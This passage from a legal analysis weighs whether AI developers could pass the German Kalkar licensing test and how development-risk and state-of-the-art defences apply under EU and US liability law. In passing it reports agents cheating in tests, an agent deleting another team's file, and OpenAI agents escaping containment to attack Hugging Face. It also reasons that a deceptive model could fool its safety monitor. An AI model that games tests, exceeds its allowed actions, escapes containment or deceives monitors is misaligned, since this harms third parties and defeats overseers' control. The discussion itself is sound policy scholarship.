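The middle case is complicated because, while a factory can buy the better filter, OpenAI does not sell its training methods to competitors. Gray Swan's scores measure how well a method worked but do not reveal what it was. An authority could instead require a result, much as EU emission limits are based on what the best plants achieve, but it would then need more precise measurements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, for example, but Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the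 public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

### Applying the Kalkar test to an AI catastrophe

Most of the cheating in these tests would do limited damage. In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The Kalkar test, by contrast, was made for cases where a single failure could kill many people.

No court or regulator seems to have applied the Kalkar test to AI yet. The test comes from a statute on nuclear licences, but the court based its reasoning on the state's duty to protect life and health, which is not limited to reactors. Marburger derived a general principle from that duty: the state may not admit a new kind of technology until its risks are sufficiently controllable. He meant physical dangers and expressly excluded issues such as privacy and the effect of microelectronics on jobs. A model that helped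 someone make a biological weapon, or escaped its developer's control and attacked a power grid, would be a physical danger in his sense.

If a German authority had to license such a model under section 7, the allowed probability of harm would fall as the harm got graver. A catastrophe that could kill everyone would therefore have to be less likely than a reactor accident. Marburger's examples of where danger might begin ranged from one accident per plant in 100,000 years to one in 10 million years.

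Some people who build AI put its risk much higher. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, then backed him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and personally put the probability at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over a decade would be about 1 per cent a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)). That is roughly 1,000 times the highest of Marburger's figures and 100,000 times the lowest.

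The figures are not alike, for several reasons:

- Marburger's numbers are possible limits on risk, whereas Hubinger's is an estimate of how large a risk is.
- Marburger was writing about one reactor, and Hubinger about a technology that many companies develop. If 15 developers each accounted for an equal share of the 1 per cent, each share would be about 0.07 per cent a year, still 70 times Marburger's highest figure.
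- A reactor accident, however terrible, is not the end of humanity.
- Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's accident risk from the failure rates of its parts. Hubinger gave a personal judgement about something that has never happened. The State of AI, a news site, calls such an estimate "a considered guess" and notes that other serious researchers put the risk far lower, some of them near zero.

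Spreading the risk evenly over ten years is also artificial. Hubinger judges the risk from current models to be low and worries mainly about future systems that could improve themselves. On his view, the yearly risk is presumably well below 1 per cent now and would rise above it later.

Even if Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high, the risk is still about one in 10,000 a year, ten times the most lenient of Marburger's figures. A developer also could not get a licence just by pointing out that the estimate is a guess. An authority may grant a licence only if the harm appears practically excluded, so the developer would have to provide its own evidence.

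### Whether the present evidence would be enough

Most safety data on AI models comes from the developers themselves, as Faisal notes. According to The State of AI, Hubinger cited Anthropic's own risk report when he called the risk from current models low. A licensing authority could not simply adopt a developer's conclusion, because it has to consider all tenable scientific knowledge, including the work of outside researchers.

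A developer could argue that its current model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This can be a good reason to consider a model safe, because if it plainly could not carry out an attack, an authority would not need to know whether it might attempt one. But a "low" risk could mean one in a thousand or one in 10 million, and one in a thousand is far above even the most lenient of Marburger's figures. Developers are also working to make their models more capable, so each successor would need a new argument, and at some point that argument has to rest on safeguards.

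An incident from July 2026 shows why an authority would examine those safeguards closely. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Nobody died, but a developer who relied on containment in a licence application would have to explain why it would work next time.

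On this evidence, the most capable models would probably fail the Kalkar test. An authority might approve a current model because its abilities are limited, but it would need stronger grounds than a developer's finding that the risk is low.

### Replies to the comparison

Defenders of the current rules can reply that no developer has to pass this test, because the AI Act does not license models. A developer notifies the Commission, sends the AI Office its documents and may sell the model unless somebody intervenes. Unlike a reactor, which stays closed while its safety is in doubt, a model stays on sale until the AI Office has enough evidence to act. The constitutional duty to protect life does not directly fill this gap, because it binds the German state and not AI companies.

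The lack of accepted accident probabilities is a more basic difficulty. Engineers have to calculate a reactor accident rate as low as one in 100,000 years, because establishing it by observation would take about 300,000 accident-free years of operation for 95 per cent confidence. If a cooling pump fails once in 1,000 demands and an independent backup also fails once in 1,000, both fail about once in a million demands. This calculation works only if the failures are independent, so engineers take great trouble to keep them independent, for instance by giving the pumps separate power supplies.

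AI safeguards cannot be assumed to fail independently. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and use a second model to monitor its answers. But a model capable of deceiving its trainers may also be capable of deceiving the monitor, so multiplying the two failure rates could make the system look far safer than it is. The Kalkar test can still be applied without a reliable failure rate, because the court never set a numerical threshold. But an authority would then have to depend on expert judgement, and the experts disagree enormously.

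The strictest tier, the state of science and technology, might also demand little of developers in a young field if authorities count only established knowledge. Hardly anyone has established how a future AI system might escape human control or which safeguards would prevent it, so a developer could then meet the standard with fairly modest precautions.

The Wyhl judgment supports the opposite conclusion, because it extended precaution to harm that science can neither confirm nor rule out. The European Commission's code tends toward the same approach. It invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot be fully assessed from the available data. Under the code, companies should also consider where AI trends are heading when they identify risks.

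The choice between these readings would matter most for the systems that worry Hubinger. Fortune reports that he also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If an authority considered the suspected risk of losing control of such a system serious enough to require precautions, a company that admitted having no such plan could not get a licence for it under section 7. Under Article 55, the company would have to assess and mitigate the risk, and if it had signed the Code, it would also have to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

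## Does meeting the state of the art protect a developer from liability?

The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so someone harmed by an AI system has to sue under liability law. The developer may respond that its safeguards were as good as anyone's. That argument helps little under EU product liability law, which does not depend on fault. It helps more in the United States, but how much depends on the state and on whether "state of the art" means what the industry usually does or what was technically feasible.

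### The development-risk defence

The main EU law is the new Product Liability Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It treats software as a product, however the maker supplies it. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost private data, so the directive does not compensate a job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly ranks last.

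Under the development-risk defence in Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. The EU's 1985 directive had a similar defence, but it covered only the state of knowledge when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The new directive adds the period in which the product is within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers practically never gives up control.

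The directive joins the two periods with "or", but the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), does not let a manufacturer choose whichever suits it. Under the bill's explanatory notes, if the manufacturer still controls the product when the harm occurs, knowledge at that time counts. The manufacturer therefore has to keep following the science and fix defects that become discoverable later.

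Member states may keep existing exclusions of the defence, or introduce new ones for specific categories of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products under the old directive. The German bill keeps an existing exclusion for genetically modified organisms, on the ground that genetic engineering can cause harm that nobody foresaw during development. A government could make much the same argument about AI, but the bill does not exclude the defence for AI. A study for the European Commission supported keeping the defence, because it protects incentives to innovate and pushes firms to keep up with state-of-the-art knowledge.

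The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Its first published text said "after 9 December", but *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2026) corrected this in May. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the Bundestag passed the German law in October and that it also takes effect on 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, so a major update could bring an older chatbot under the new rules.

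### Whose knowledge counts

The leading case on the defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The British statute based the defence on what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to discover. The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence, since a producer could rely on the usual precautions in its industry.

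The Commission lost because it had not shown that British courts would apply the statute wrongly. But the court read the defence narrowly. It held that the defence depends on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, not on the practices and safety standards of the producer's industry. Whether the particular producer had that knowledge is irrelevant.

Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, illustrated accessibility with a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal. A European producer could hardly be expected to find that article, but it should know of one in an international English-language journal. AI researchers usually post their papers online for anyone to read, so a developer will rarely be able to argue that published work was inaccessible, though it could argue this about a rival's secret test results. If the developer's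 own secret tests had revealed a defect, it could hardly prove that nobody could have discovered it. Under Article 9 of the directive, a court can order the developer to hand over those results if the claim is plausible.

This puts the defence close to the third German tier, the state of science and technology, and the German bill uses that term. Tesauro thought even an isolated scientific opinion could make a risk foreseeable, whereas Marburger counted only established knowledge. The court did not expressly adopt Tesauro's view on this point.

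### Known dangers that nobody can prevent

The defence covers defects that nobody could discover, but not well-known dangers that nobody can prevent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice drew this distinction in 1995, in a case where a refillable bottle of mineral water had exploded and injured a child. The bottler argued that no inspection technology could find every tiny crack in a used bottle. The court held that consumers may still expect a bottle without such damage. It rejected the defence because the danger of bursting bottles was well known, even though nobody could have found the crack in this one.

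In 2009 the same court considered a design problem in a BMW whose side airbags had inflated without a collision. The driver blamed them for a stroke. The judges said that a manufacturer must adopt the safety measures that the latest state of science and technology makes possible. They warned against equating this with usual industry practice, since a whole industry can fall behind. But they did not require designs that exist only on paper or are still in trials. The court used the wording of the third tier, but its standard is roughly that of the second tier, Stand der Technik.

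If a danger still remains, the manufacturer has to weigh the kind and extent of the risk, its probability and the benefit of the product. It may have to keep the product off the market entirely. Otherwise it has to warn users of serious dangers so that they can decide whether to accept them. The court sent the case back for further findings. The court's test is less strict than section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, because a useful product can stay on the market even when a necessary precaution does not exist.

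### A chatbot that gets a dose wrong

Suppose a chatbot makes up a dose for a heart medicine and tells a patient to take ten times the safe amount, and the patient ends up in hospital. Developers have known for years that language models make things up. The development-risk defence fails because the danger was known, even though no developer can completely prevent such errors.

The patient still has to show that the chatbot was defective. The developer might argue that the public knows chatbots make mistakes and is not entitled to expect perfect answers. Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues describe a long disagreement among European lawyers about whether a court may also weigh a product's risks against its benefits in deciding this. If it may, the patient could argue that the developer should have made the chatbot look up doses in a medical database or refuse to give them. Small print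 telling users to check important information would not be enough, because recital 31 of the directive says that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe (Council of the European Union, 2024).

Suppose the chatbot does take doses from a reliable database and copies them correctly in every test. It goes wrong only after an unusual series of earlier questions, through a mechanism that no researcher has described and no known test would reveal. This is the developer's best case for the defence, but the patient's lawyer will bring up the mineral-water bottle case. Nobody could have found the crack in that bottle either, and the bottler still lost because everyone knew that bottles could burst.

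The outcome depends on how broadly the court describes the danger. The developer loses if the danger is that "a chatbot may give a wrong dose", but may win if it is the particular mechanism behind the error. Recital 32 favours the patient, since under it a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. However, the defence would be almost useless for AI if every unexpected output counted as a known danger, and lawmakers kept it in a directive they had rewritten partly with AI in mind. A court might therefore choose a description somewhere in between.

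The developer's defence also weakens over time. If a researcher publishes the mechanism in March and another patient gets a wrong dose in June, the developer can no longer say that nobody could have discovered the defect. The developer controlled the chatbot throughout and could have changed it.

### What following a standard proves

Complying with a harmonised standard can give a high-risk system a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but not a presumption that the product is free of defects. Under the directive, a court considers safety requirements among all the other circumstances, and it can find that the public was entitled to expect more safety than they provide.

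Software that reads medical scans might pass every test in the relevant standard even though published research had already shown that such software often misses a certain type of tumour. If it missed a tumour of that type, the patient could still win a claim against the manufacturer. The certificate would help the manufacturer show that it had met the legal requirements, and perhaps that its testing was sensible, but it would not prove that the missed tumour was undiscoverable.

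The directive provides a defence for defects due to compliance with legal requirements, but recital 49 limits it to cases where compliance was "precisely the reason" for the defect. Compliance with a voluntary standard will rarely qualify, because the manufacturer could have chosen another method.

Violating a mandatory safety requirement has a clearer effect. If the claimant shows that the product violates one meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, the court presumes the product defective, and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption. Departing from a voluntary standard does not trigger the presumption by itself. The claimant has to show a breach of the underlying law, and the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

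If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a claimant need only show that the defect is likely, without proving a breach. Under recital 48, the claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to establish that difficulty. The developer can contest this too.

### The tugs without radios

*The Development Risk Defence*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, distinguishes the European defence from the "state-of-the-art defence", which it associates with negligence. In American negligence law, the question is whether the defendant took reasonable care, and custom, meaning what the industry usually does, is evidence of that.

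The classic case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast. They had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the forecasts of a gale. Other tugs heard the forecasts and took shelter, but these two carried on and lost two barges. The tugs' owners argued in their defense that most tug companies did not supply radios.

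Judge Learned Hand found the tugs unseaworthy anyway. A reliable radio cost little, and with one the captains would have heard about the storm. He wrote that an entire trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what is required. He added that there was not really a custom to defer to, since some tugs had radios and others did not.

Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P times the loss L, or B < P × L. Suppose a safeguard costing an AI developer $2 million a year would prevent an accident that has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year and would cause $500 million of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so leaving out the safeguard is negligent even if no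 competitor uses it. If the safeguard cost $20 million a year, the developer would not be negligent under the formula for omitting it. Under the Kalkar test, a 2 per cent chance of a deadly accident would be far too high whatever the safeguard cost.

### What was feasible

In American product liability law, "state of the art" often means what was technically feasible when the defendant sold the product. A safeguard can be state of the art in this sense before anyone sells a product that has it.

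The Third Restatement, an influential 1998 summary of product liability law by the American Law Institute, uses feasibility to decide whether a design is defective. A claimant generally must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. An expert may convince the jury that such a design was practical even if no manufacturer had adopted it. If nobody could have built a safer version at an acceptable cost, the claimant normally loses. The Restatement leaves open an exception for products so dangerous and of so little use that nobody should sell them. This exception resembles the last step in the German airbag judgment.

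In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), by contrast, the New Jersey Supreme Court did not let asbestos manufacturers defend themselves by arguing that nobody had known of the danger at the time. Workers who had fallen ill from asbestos had sued them for failing to warn of it. The court reasoned that strict liability concerned the safety of the product, not the manufacturer's conduct, and that the companies could spread the cost of injuries through their prices. It also doubted that juries could reliably establish what science could have discovered decades earlier. Under this rule, even the developer whose chatbot failed through an unknown mechanism would be liable for not warning about it. But two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, the same court confined *Beshada* to its facts, and most American courts require a warning only about risks that the manufacturer could have known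 about.

Some states use the term in statutes. In Arizona, a manufacturer has a complete defence to a claim of inadequate design if the design conformed to the state of the art when it first sold the product. The statute defines the state of the art as the technical, mechanical and scientific knowledge that existed and was reasonably feasible to use. In Colorado, conforming to the state of the art only creates a presumption that the product is not defective, which the claimant can rebut. Colorado's statute expressly distinguishes the state of the art from industry standards, so a developer cannot get the presumption just by showing that it did what its competitors did.

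### Suits against AI developers

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. One of the court's reasons was that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, while OpenAI had evidence of industry-leading work to reduce errors and of its warnings to users. Walters argued that releasing a system known to invent facts was careless in itself, but the court said this would amount to strict liability.

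European product liability law would not have helped Walters, because it does not cover harm to reputation. If ChatGPT had instead made up a drug dose, OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors would not have been a defence under that law once the claimant had proved a defect.

American strict liability covers products, so developers can argue that a chatbot is a service or that its output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas the characters expressed. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never ruled on whether the design was defective.

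The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. Their case relies on the claim that a safer design was feasible with existing technology. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm without ending the conversation, although the company already had ChatGPT block requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms.

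In August 2025, a Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance software and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Among other things, the claimants had made a similar argument, that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to the kind of roads it was designed for. Tesla contested the verdict.

### Whether AI developers have a custom yet

Some lawyers think courts should respect custom more than Hand did. Richard Epstein argued in *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* (1992) that custom deserves particular weight where the parties deal with each other voluntarily, because customers can take their business elsewhere if the usual precautions are too weak. On this view, a jury that knows little about training language models should be slow to overrule the few companies that do. If those companies all test for a danger the same way and have published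 their reasons, their shared practice is probably better evidence of reasonable care than the testimony of one expert hired by the claimant.

The opposite view is that the industry is too young and too small to have an established custom. The practice of two or three companies may simply reflect how fast they are racing each other. Their results, for example in Gray Swan's tests for cheating, also differ too widely to suggest a shared standard of care. If courts deferred to custom, developers would also have a reason to keep the usual precautions cheap, and a handful of companies can do that more easily than hundreds of tug owners.

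However, a lack of industry custom does not always help the claimant. Walters lost partly because he could not show what a careful developer would have done, which is easier to show when the defendant ignored an established practice. Written commitments such as the EU's Code of Practice may supply some of this evidence. An American court would not have to follow the Code, but a claimant could use it to show that other developers considered a safeguard practical.

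Epstein's argument is also stronger for some victims than for others. A company that buys a coding agent can compare safety tests and choose a different supplier. People killed in an attack planned with a model's help never chose the model or agreed to its safeguards, so customers' acceptance of the industry's usual precautions is weak evidence that those precautions were enough for these victims.
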